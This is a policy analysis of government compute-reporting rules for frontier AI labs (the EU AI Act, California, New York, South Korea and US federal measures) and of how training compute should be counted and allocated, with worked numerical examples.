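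Reporting to a third party reduces this risk, but aggregation may not remove it when there are so few companies. Until 2023, US antitrust agencies had guidance for health care that protected some exchanges of price and cost data, and lawyers in other industries used it as a rule of thumb. It applied if a third party collected the data, the data were more than three months old, at least five companies contributed, and none accounted for more than 25% of any published statistic. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would each account for more than 25% of a five-lab total. An evaluator that works inside several labs, as METR does at Anthropic and OpenAI, also has to avoid passing one company's plans to another.

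The legal risk is much lower when a lab decides on its own to publish how it used compute in the past, as Anthropic did with one week in July. Antitrust law targets agreements, and a company doesn't need its rivals' consent to publish its own records. The lawsuit gives labs a reason to be careful about discussing next year's compute with each other, but little reason to keep last year's allocation secret.

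## What must developers report to governments about compute?

Governments can demand figures that labs would rather keep secret, but as of December 2026 they demand very few. Of the AI laws in force in the European Union, California and South Korea, only the EU's explicitly requires developers to document how much compute they used to train a model. The other two use a training compute threshold mainly to decide which models to regulate, so a developer has to know whether a model crosses it but doesn't have to disclose by how much.

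### The European Union: a notification and a file

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will, so the notification can come while the model is still in training. The Commission must publish a list of these models, but the Act doesn't require the list to include their compute.

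According to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *AI Act Documents*, a model's technical documentation must include the computational resources used for training (such as the number of FLOP), the training time and the model's energy consumption. A developer that doesn't know the energy consumption can estimate it from the compute. For example, DeepSeek-V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours, at about 1,450 watts per chip, would come to roughly 4 gigawatt-hours, excluding cooling. An official could also reverse the calculation to check a claimed number of GPU-hours against an electricity bill.

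The European Commission's *Article 53* requires developers to keep this documentation up to date and provide it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, on request rather than on a schedule. The Commission's *Codice di condotta per l'uso dell'IA per finalità generali* (2025), a code of practice that developers can follow to show compliance, says each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only items that are "strictly necessary" for the office's tasks at the time. Officials must keep the answers confidential, so the public wouldn't know whether the AI Office has training figures for every frontier model or for hardly any.

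The office can also request additional information if it needs it to assess whether a developer is complying with the Act. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for missing or misleading answers. These powers only help with questions about compliance. Officials could demand the records behind a model's training compute figure if they suspected the lab had undercounted, but they would struggle to identify a duty under the Act that justified asking how the lab divides its chips between safety research and everything else.

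It is unclear whether the Act covers models that a lab uses only internally. The Act mainly regulates models that companies place on the EU market. One of its recitals, which are passages that guide interpretation, exempts models used for purely internal processes under certain conditions, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A lab that trained a 10^26 FLOP model only to generate data for other models could argue that the Act applies to it or that it doesn't.

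### California and New York: risk summaries without compute figures

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model that it intends to train with more than that amount. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

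When a frontier developer releases a frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments. The report doesn't have to include training compute. Nor does publishing a report show that a model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, because labs can publish the same information for smaller models, and some were already doing so before the law.

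SB 53 is unusual in also covering models before their release. A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its frontier models internally. It must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The law doesn't require developers to include details such as the share of their experiments that AI agents run. The public can't get the summaries through a records request. The office's annual public reports, due from January 2027, must cover safety incidents but don't have to cover internal use.

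The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent that much on compute about every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

New York's RAISE Act will impose nearly the same duties as California's law from 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two states require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports. The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same 10^26 threshold. It also requires developers to send quarterly summaries of internal-use risk to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, unless the office agrees to a different schedule. The summaries stay confidential.

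New York also requires large frontier developers to register by filing a statement every two years with their names, addresses, major owners and contact people. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed, so the public will know that each one has trained, or started to train, at least one model above 10^26 operations. Some labs have not confirmed this themselves. Developers don't have to give the number of such models or their size in the statement.

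An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act came closer to measuring a developer's overall use of compute. It applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The final version replaced that test with California's revenue test. The old test would still have missed most research compute because it excluded experiments and smaller models, but a developer near the threshold would have had to add up its spending across several models.

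New York's office, unlike California's, can write rules, and the law allows it to consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could try to require compute figures this way without a new law, though a developer might challenge such a rule in court as going beyond what the legislature intended.

### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of AI systems above a compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A government decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute and adds conditions about how advanced and how risky the system is, so a system above 10^26 FLOP can still fall outside the rules.

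The developer tells the ministry what it did about safety, and the Act doesn't require anyone to publish that account. The developer presumably must be able to justify its FLOP count if the ministry questions whether a system is covered. But neither the threshold nor the safety duties require the company to break down its other computing.

### The reports Washington planned to collect

The United States came closest to requiring regular compute reports in 2023 and 2024. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law about industrial capacity, to require companies to tell the Commerce Department about current and planned training runs above 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report how they protected these models from theft and how the models performed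 in safety tests.

The order also required any company that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report the cluster's location and total computing power. It defined a large cluster as one in a single data centre, with fast links between its machines and a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. That is about 101,000 H100s at their rated 16-bit speed, or half as many at their 8-bit speed. A cluster of that size could finish a training run of 10^26 operations, the order's other reporting threshold, in about a month.

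In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, proposed turning this into a quarterly report. Companies would have reported any training run or cluster above the thresholds that they had started or planned to start within six months. BIS would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days, and the answers would have been confidential. It expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies.

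President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and BIS never made the rule final.

Under the rule, BIS would have learned how large a cluster was, but not what it was used for. The size shows how much research could take place there, including experiments too small to report individually. A lab that rented its chips might not have had to report the cluster, because the duty fell on whoever acquired or possessed it. Still, after two years of these reports, the government would have known when each large American cluster came online, which outsiders now estimate from satellite images and remarks to investors.

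### The 2026 framework and the chip rule

In June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). According to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026), the order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before their release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. The same article reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Labs deciding whether to volunteer will have known that the government had this power.

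Officials can learn a lot about what a model can do by testing it for 30 days, but they can't measure its training compute that way. Outsiders don't know whether officials ask for that figure separately, because the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework in early November, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026). This could be the most informative arrangement in the world if labs are handing over compute figures, but they may not be handing over any.

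A separate federal rule concerns who uses American chips abroad. Since 19 November 2026, advanced AI chips have needed a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese labs had been using data centres in other countries to rent Nvidia chips they couldn't import. A licence application probably tells officials how many chips a site will have and who its main customers are. Those details would help in estimating Chinese labs' capacity, but the rule doesn't require American labs to report regularly on how they use their own chips.

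### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The main proposed federal law is H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors from both parties and shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026. The bill had not become law by early December.

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) again starts from models above 10^26 operations. It then sorts their developers by how much they earned and spent over the previous three years:

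- A large frontier developer had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large frontier developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

The spending test covers money spent on developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, whether a company's accounts treat it as an immediate expense or spread it over several years. Spending on experiments and unreleased models would therefore count. But the registration statement, much like New York's, would contain only names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a company wouldn't have to report its total there. The public could infer from the list of registered developers that each had spent at least $1 billion in three years. That is of almost no use for the leading labs, since Anthropic's compute bill reached $1 billion about every nine days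 in the third quarter of 2026, though some of that was for serving customers.

Large developers would send the Commerce Department a quarterly summary of risks from internal use, as in California, and hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they were following their own safety frameworks. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organisation to judge whether those frameworks were good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months and could see any unredacted records and systems reasonably necessary for this. It would have to describe any material limits on its access, so the report would at least mention a dispute like the one between Apollo and OpenAI.

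A verifier could examine compute logs if it thought they were relevant to risk, for example to find out how much internal inference a lab's monitoring system had failed to cover. The bill wouldn't require the verifier to examine these logs or to report how the lab allocated its compute. The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could require more information from very large developers by regulation, so compute reporting could be required later, as it could in New York.

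The Commerce Secretary would also be able to suspend the development or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The reporting sections do not require a developer to disclose that it has begun a particular training run, so the Secretary would depend on verifiers, incident reports, risk summaries or employees to learn about a dangerous model before its release.

The bill would also block states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California and New York laws, and one from Illinois, as targets. The public wouldn't lose any compute figures, because the California and New York laws don't produce any. But the bill would probably prevent New York's office from using its rule-making power to start collecting them.

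An older Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal focuses on testing. It would require developers with systems above a compute threshold to take part in an Energy Department evaluation programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

### No report on experiments or allocation

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Main compute trigger | Compute information the government gets | What the public sees |
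|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Model above 10^25 FLOP | Notification; training FLOP, time and energy on request | List of models |
| California SB 53 | In force | Model above 10^26 | No figures required | Safety frameworks and release reports, without compute |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Model above 10^26 | No figures required | Same as California, plus a list of developers |
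| South Korea AI Basic Act | In force | System at 10^26, with other conditions | No allocation or research total | No required publication of safety results |
| US Executive Order 14110 and 2024 proposal | Ended in 2025 | Run above 10^26, or cluster at 10^20 operations per second | Planned runs; clusters' location and size | Nothing |
| US FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | Model above 10^26 | No figures required, but regulators could add them for the largest developers | List of developers, redacted audits |

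None of these regimes requires, or would have required, developers to report how they divide compute among research, safety work and customers. None requires a report on experiments as such.

Unreleased models are a partial exception. If a lab in California internally uses an unreleased model trained with more than 10^26 operations and assesses the risk, the state gets a summary of that assessment. The EU may get a notification during training. But a lab that trains a large model, finds it disappointing and deletes it may have nothing to summarise for California, even though the failed run would interest people following the pace of research.

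A lab can use a large amount of compute without having to report it. Suppose it runs 1,000 experiments of 10^24 FLOP each, less than a third of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. Together they use 10^27 FLOP, ten times the American threshold, but they would take under 5% of the chip time that OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 could supply in a year. The experiments wouldn't trigger a report anywhere unless the rules for counting a model's compute assigned some of them to a later model.

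Lawmakers had two sensible reasons to start with models. Someone can misuse or lose control of a particular model, and a developer can test it, so it makes sense to attach safety duties to it. Developers could also estimate training compute before they started. Both reasons still hold, but neither helps a regulator find out how much research a lab is doing.

### If the leading models use less than 10^26

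A second problem is that laws with a threshold of 10^26 operations may not cover some of the most capable models. Kaplan said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that. How much this gap matters depends on whether a duty applies to a model or to its developer.

A hypothetical lab has $10 billion in annual revenue and four models. It trained one with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and the other three, including its best, with 6 × 10^25 each. Under SB 53, the first model makes the lab a large frontier developer, so it has to publish a safety framework. But the framework, release reports and quarterly summaries of internal use only have to cover that model, because it is the lab's only frontier model. SB 53 encourages developers to report safety incidents with smaller models but doesn't require it. The lab could use its best model to run most of its research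 without telling the state.

If the lab had instead stopped training the first model at 9 × 10^25, SB 53 wouldn't apply to the lab, regardless of its revenue or total research compute.

Protecting whistleblowers is one duty in SB 53 that does apply to the developer itself. A frontier developer can't punish employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report, with reasonable cause, that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. For this purpose, the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers risks from any of the company's foundation models, a category with no compute threshold. Such an employee at the invented lab would therefore be protected when reporting a danger from the smaller, better model, even though the lab had no duty to report on it. The protection also seems to continue if all the company's later models are smaller, because a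 company that "has trained" one frontier model remains a frontier developer.

Anthropic hasn't published which of its models were trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so outsiders can't tell which of these duties apply to which Claude model. The company is a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above that threshold, or has started training one that will exceed it. Even if it isn't one yet, it will become one if its next big pretraining run uses anywhere near Nesov's guess of 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

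The EU is in a better position because its threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. All four of the invented lab's models would be above it, as would Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at very roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Some capable models may already be below the threshold, but the Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or reach justify it. The Commission can also change the threshold as training methods improve.

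American lawmakers have left less room to change which models are covered. California's Department of Technology can only recommend updates to the state's definitions, which it must do by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It has to consider whether people other than the developer could verify that a model is covered, which the 10^26 test currently makes very difficult. The FRONTIER Act would require the Under Secretary to take better algorithms into account when reviewing the threshold, but would only allow the Under Secretary to raise it. Better algorithms are usually a reason to lower the threshold, since they let a developer build an equally dangerous model with less compute.

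Lowering the threshold would bring more models into these laws, including some from much smaller companies, and would still leave out experiments. A test based on the developer's total spending would avoid both problems. The FRONTIER Act already contains such a test, but applies it only to companies that have also trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Without that condition, Anthropic would probably count as a very large developer whatever the size of its models. Its research compute alone cost roughly $8.6 billion or more in the 18 months to June 2026, which would have put it close to the $10 billion line even before counting salaries.

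## What should count towards a model's training compute or cost?

A legal threshold of 10^26 operations only works if all developers count the same things. Some of the computation behind a model happens outside its main training run, in jobs that could reasonably be counted or left out. Without a rule, each developer will decide for itself which jobs to include, and one close to the threshold has a reason to choose the smaller total.

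### One invented model, several totals

Suppose a lab pretrains a model with 150 billion active parameters on 60 trillion tokens. Five trillion of those tokens are synthetic text from a teacher, an older model with 300 billion active parameters that the lab had trained on 45 trillion tokens. The teacher generated 20 trillion tokens, and the lab discarded 15 trillion of them. In reinforcement learning, the new model generates 40 trillion tokens of attempts, and the lab trains it on 10 trillion of those.

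At six operations per active parameter for each token trained on, and two for each token generated, the total grows like this:

| What the lab counts | Adds (FLOP) | Running total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.4 × 10^25 | 5.4 × 10^25 |
| Training on the RL attempts | 0.9 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^25 |
| Generating the RL attempts | 1.2 × 10^25 | 7.5 × 10^25 |
| Generating the synthetic text it kept | 0.3 × 10^25 | 7.8 × 10^25 |
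| Generating the synthetic text it discarded | 0.9 × 10^25 | 8.7 × 10^25 |
| Training the teacher | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.68 × 10^26 |

The model is either 46% below the American threshold or 68% above it, depending on what counts towards its training compute. If the teacher's training doesn't count, the teacher and the new model are both below 10^26 operations, and California's law doesn't apply to the lab.

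In a reply to backslashN, Nesov speculates that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 might have been partly distilled from Mythos 5, a larger model that Nesov thinks may have taken more than 10^26 FLOP to train. If both guesses are right, Opus 4.8 could be below the threshold when only its own training compute is counted, but well above it when the compute used to train Mythos 5 is included.

### Seven principles

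Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles for counting both compute and money:

1. Count everything the developer spent on the project, including work the final model didn't strictly need. Otherwise a developer can train an expensive teacher, distil it into a cheap student and report only the student. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted cost leaves out the R1 model that helped to teach it.
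2. Leave out open models and data that the developer got for free. Records of what went into them are often unreliable, and competitors can start from them too. A developer could abuse this exemption by publishing its own half-finished model and then building on it, so regulators might still count anything it had released in, say, the previous six months.
3. Leave out work that only reduces risks to society. If safety work counted, a developer could stay below a threshold by skipping it.
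4. Accept reasonable estimates. A developer that buys answers from another company's model often can't know exactly how much compute produced them.
5. Require an itemised report that auditors can check. For each activity, the developer would show its calculation and justify any estimate or exemption, which makes it harder to hide a convenient assumption inside a total.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, and make either one enough to trigger the rules. Text written by people is expensive but takes no compute, while machine-generated text is cheap but takes a lot. With only one threshold, a developer could switch between them to stay below it.
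7. Update the thresholds and counting rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months, so that new training methods don't make them useless.

The exemption for safety work is probably the hardest to apply. Casper and colleagues would exempt filtering child sexual abuse material out of training data, training a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks. If a model had already used 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP and its refusal training would take another 2 × 10^24, that training would push the model over a 10^26 FLOP threshold unless it were exempt.

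But the exemption gives developers a reason to label ordinary training as safety work. Casper and colleagues would therefore allow the exemption only if the work doesn't make the model more capable and the developer provides a rigorous justification that someone else could audit.

### How the European Union counts

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give much more detailed rules. They aren't binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement of the AI Act on them.

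Developers generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and they always count compute that directly adjusted its parameters. They also count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including data they discard. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100. If it merges several models or starts from an existing one, it adds the compute used to train those models.

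Developers can leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave)
- exploratory research and failed data experiments that helped only by teaching people something
- training the teacher used in distillation
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score attempts in RL
- repeating calculations to save memory.

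The invented model's total under these rules is 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP, counting everything except the teacher's training. That is far above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so excluding the teacher makes no difference to this model. It would matter for a student that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and learned from a teacher that took ten times as much. Casper and colleagues had credited an earlier draft of the guidelines with counting teachers' training compute. The final version excludes it, which reopens the loophole that worried them most, although the Commission can still designate a capable student as posing systemic risk.

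Developers can estimate the total from chip time or by counting operations, as long as they believe the answer is accurate to within 30%. They should make the estimate before the main pretraining run starts. If it is above 10^25 operations, they send the Commission the figure, to two significant figures, and explain how they got it. The 30% margin is larger than the amount of compute at issue in some disputes about what to include. If American regulators accepted the same margin, a lab could in good faith report 8.7 × 10^25 for a model that actually took 1.1 × 10^26.

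According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the guidelines also treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider, with its own legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the invented model, that threshold would be 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP, or about $41 million of chip time at $2 per GPU-hour and 40% utilisation.

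A company that can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a fixed threshold instead. If the original model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about $5 million of chip time. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore make other companies responsible for much smaller modifications. If the original developer modifies the model itself, the Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the extra compute to its total.

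### California's shorter rule

Under California's SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a model's training compute includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, has almost the same wording.

Under this rule, the invented model's total is at least 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or 7.5 × 10^25 if reinforcement learning includes generating the attempts. A regulator could argue that making the synthetic text was part of the original training run. It would be harder to argue that training the teacher was part of that run too, since the lab used that compute to train a different model.

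SB 53 also differs from the EU's rules in how it treats companies that modify existing models. A company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model probably isn't a frontier developer under SB 53, because only the compute it uses itself, or intends to use, seems to count.

| Item | Casper and colleagues | European Commission | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Count | Count | Count |
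| Private synthetic data | Count | Count, including discarded data | Not mentioned |
| Training the lab's own teacher | Count | Leave out | Not mentioned |
| Discarded versions of the model | Count | Unclear | Not mentioned |
| Exploratory research | Grey area | Leave out | Not mentioned |
| Repeated calculations | Count | Leave out | Not mentioned |
| Training a model to refuse criminal requests | Leave out, if justified | Count | Count |

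### Failed runs and small experiments

Labs sometimes train several versions of a model and keep one. Suppose the lab in the example trains three versions through the last fifth of pretraining, each on a different mix of text. The two it discards take about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would raise the total under the EU's rules from 8.7 × 10^25 to 1.09 × 10^26.

Casper and colleagues would count the discarded versions, because a developer could otherwise try many and report only the compute used for the best one. The European Commission doesn't mention this case, and its reasoning could support either answer. It counts all 100 samples because the developer needed them to find the best 10, and the lab likewise needed all three versions to find the best one. But a lab could argue that the two discarded versions only showed its researchers which mix of text was best. Counting them seems more consistent,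 since the lab released the result of the selection. The Commission's exclusion fits better when a run fails completely and the lab starts again with a new design.

Small experiments are harder to assign to a model. If 1,000 experiments take 10^27 FLOP in total and lead to five models, an equal split adds 2 × 10^26 FLOP to each. That is more than the total in the invented model's table. The lab could also reduce each model's share by releasing more models. Casper and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is inevitable and rely on the itemised report to show what the developer did.

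The Commission's decision to leave out exploratory research is more workable for a threshold that applies to individual models. Going by Denain and Wu's estimates, adding all other research would multiply a typical model's cost by four to ten, and the result would mostly measure the size of the lab's research programme.

### Distillation from another company's model

Anthropic accused MiniMax of extracting 13 million exchanges from Claude. If each exchange was 2,000 tokens long and Claude had 450 billion active parameters, Nesov's revised guess for Opus 4, processing them all took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Nesov's revised guesses imply that training Opus 4 took about 3,000 times as much.

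If a developer trained a model on exchanges with Claude, the EU's rules would count the compute used to generate those exchanges, provided they weren't public, but not the compute used to train Claude. Casper and colleagues would count what a developer incurs through its own activities, purchases and partnerships, which also seems to leave out a competitor's training run. Even their broad count would therefore miss most of the effort behind a model distilled from a rival's. But if the rival's whole training run were counted, a start-up that trained a small model on a chatbot's answers would face the same rules as the company that built the chatbot.

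An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act had a sensible compromise, which was to treat a distilled model as a frontier model if its teacher was one and the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. The distilled model's developer would only have needed to know whether the teacher was a frontier model, and small projects would have been exempt.

### Repeated calculations and low-precision arithmetic

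During training, chips store intermediate results until they are needed to adjust the parameters. A developer that is short of memory can discard these results and calculate them again later. Recalculating all of them adds about two operations per parameter for each token to the usual six. For the invented model, that adds 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which raises the total counted under the EU's rules to 1.08 × 10^26.

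Casper and colleagues would count these repeated calculations because the chips perform them, and because they worry that exclusions let developers leave out large parts of their work. The Commission has the better argument for excluding them. The calculations don't make the model more capable, so counting them would give two identical models different totals because one lab had less memory. A developer that uses the standard formula leaves them out automatically, while one that estimates compute from how busy its chips are has to subtract them.

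The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. If an 8-bit operation counted as half of a 16-bit one, a lab could halve its total by changing the number format while training the same model on the same text. California's law counts "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer can't avoid the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic either.

The drawback is that runs with equal FLOP totals can take very different amounts of chip time. In the thread started by backslashN, Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips do 8-bit arithmetic 4.4 times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic, while on older chips it is usually twice as fast. At equal utilisation, a 16-bit run of 10^26 FLOP on Rubin chips would therefore take 4.4 times as many chip-hours as an 8-bit run of the same size.

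### Market price or actual cost?

A threshold can also be an amount of money. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have calculated the cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training began, according to the California State Assembly.

The choice of price matters a lot. At 70 million H100 GPU-hours, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost:

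- $84 million at $1.20 per GPU-hour, the low end of what Epoch AI assumes Meta was paying on long contracts
- $140 million at $2
- $315 million at $4.50, roughly what Google agreed to pay SpaceX
- about $7 million if a lab owned its chips and counted only their electricity, at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

If cost is calculated from average market prices, a lab can't get below the threshold by negotiating a good contract or buying its own chips. Actual cost is easier to audit because labs have invoices. It is also easier to use when a developer buys answers from another company's model, since the developer knows what it paid even if it doesn't know how much compute the answers took. With either measure, a fixed dollar threshold will allow larger training runs if computing gets cheaper.

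SB 1047 covered a model only if it exceeded both a compute threshold and a cost threshold, so a developer could avoid coverage by staying below either one. Casper and colleagues want a model to be covered if it exceeds either one. The bill's cost test also counted only spending on computing, so a developer could have stayed below it by replacing synthetic data with expensive text written by people.

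### Which count suits which purpose?

A narrow count works well as a first filter. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is currently the most suitable metric for identifying general-purpose models that deserve further scrutiny, partly because developers can measure it early. A broader count is harder to measure early because a lab can't know in advance how many experiments will fail. Narrow totals are also easier to compare because they depend less on how each lab organises its research.

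Narrower counts are also less work for small developers. Broadening the count without raising the threshold brings in more models, just as lowering the threshold would. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed American threshold of 10^25 FLOPs because of the cost to smaller developers. He said the threshold was about 100 times below leading models. That may be true of some, but Kaplan put most of Anthropic's 2026 models below 10^26 FLOPs, so they were less than ten times above the proposed threshold.

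A broad count is harder to game and closer to the real effort. It is more useful for estimating what a competitor would have to spend to repeat the work, or for judging whether a developer is big enough to take on heavier duties. Both questions are more about the developer than any one model. Counting by developer also avoids many of the arguments, because the teacher model, the discarded versions and the experiments all belong to the same lab and don't have to be divided between its models.

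The itemised report that Casper and colleagues propose would let a regulator use both counts, but it would involve more paperwork and more sensitive information to protect. The regulator could compare the hypothetical model's 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP with the threshold and also see that the lab had used another 8.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train its teacher model.

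## What would a regular report on a lab's compute allocation contain?

An itemised report on one model would still leave out most of a lab's research. A report on every job the lab runs would include that research, but the lab would then have to say what each job was for.

### Tracking how much research AI does

Chan and colleagues include compute distribution among 14 metrics for tracking how far labs have automated their own research. A lab would report how many FLOP it used for pretraining, mid-training (a stage between pretraining and post-training), post-training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and serving customers.

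The comparison between internal and external inference is the one to watch, because it helps separate automation from company growth. Internal inference should grow if AI agents take over work that human researchers used to do, but a growing company runs more of everything. Suppose a lab uses 10% of its compute for internal inference and 40% for serving customers. If its total compute doubles and the shares stay the same, the lab has probably just grown. If internal inference rises to 30% while customers still get 40%, the lab is probably relying more on AI to do its research.

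The ratio can also change for reasons unrelated to research. If engineers halve the compute needed to answer a customer's question and demand stays flat, external inference shrinks and internal inference looks more important, even though the research hasn't changed. Investor pressure can also shift compute towards or away from customers.

The choice between GPU-hours and FLOP as the unit also matters, because chips run at lower utilisation when generating text than when training. If a lab gave pretraining and internal inference equal chip time, at 30% and 10% utilisation respectively, internal inference would account for half of their combined GPU-hours but only a quarter of their combined FLOP.

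Chan and colleagues rate the metric's feasibility as moderate to high. Labs probably track compute closely already to control costs, and they reserve hardware for pretraining months ahead. The main work would be sorting jobs into categories. One AI classifier could label the jobs that staff submit to a cluster, and another could label the logs of internal agents and chats. But labs organise their research differently, so their categories may not match. The figures would also arrive late, so there might be little time left to respond by the time they showed heavy automation.

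### From job logs to a public report

Dean and Larsen have a more demanding purpose. They want a report that could prove a lab had slowed down, so their proposal for verified compute allocation disclosures starts with a log of every job. Besides the chip type and GPU-hours, what each entry contains would depend on the type of work:

| Type of work | Who started it | What else the log would record |
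|---|---|---|
| R&D | The job's owner | Code and datasets; the agent that started the job; any jobs and agents it started |
| Serving customers | The customer's key or login | Model, tokens, transcript, and whether the traffic feeds into training |
| Internal inference | An internal key | The same, plus any AI research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | The monitor's owner | Model, tokens, transcript, and which jobs it was checking |

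The links between jobs would let a reviewer trace a chain of experiments back to the agent that started it. The log would have no transcripts for customers with zero-data-retention agreements, under which the lab doesn't keep their text. For those customers, it would show how much text the model read and wrote but not what the text was about.

The lab would then convert its chip time to one unit, such as H100-equivalent hours. This can greatly change the share of computing power attributed to each use. Suppose a lab uses 100 hours on Nvidia's GB200 for research and 100 hours on Amazon's Trainium2 to serve customers. The split is even in chip-hours, but the GB200's rated speed is almost four times the Trainium2's, so research gets 79% of the computing capacity. A lab could make its research share look smaller by choosing convenient conversion ratios, which is a good reason to publish the ratios,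 as Dean and Larsen want.

Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. The lab would also estimate its idle compute. Idle chips need explaining as much as busy ones, because a lab could label chips idle and secretly use them for training. Seven percent of a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025 would be about 120,000 H100-equivalents, enough to finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under four weeks at 40% utilisation.

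Dean and Larsen compare their invented example of a normal lab with a second one, in which the lab has moved compute away from capabilities research:

| Use | Normal | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that the lab also trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers (checks for misuse) | 4% | 11% |
| Other research | 4% | 11% |
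| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The normal lab's shares add up to 98% without the customer traffic that feeds into training, which makes up the other 2%. Dean and Larsen list this traffic separately because it both serves customers and improves models. They include it in the capabilities total, which is therefore 66%, and they count it even if the lab paraphrases the text before training on it. After reallocation, the capabilities total is 20%, which implies the 1% for this traffic in the second column.

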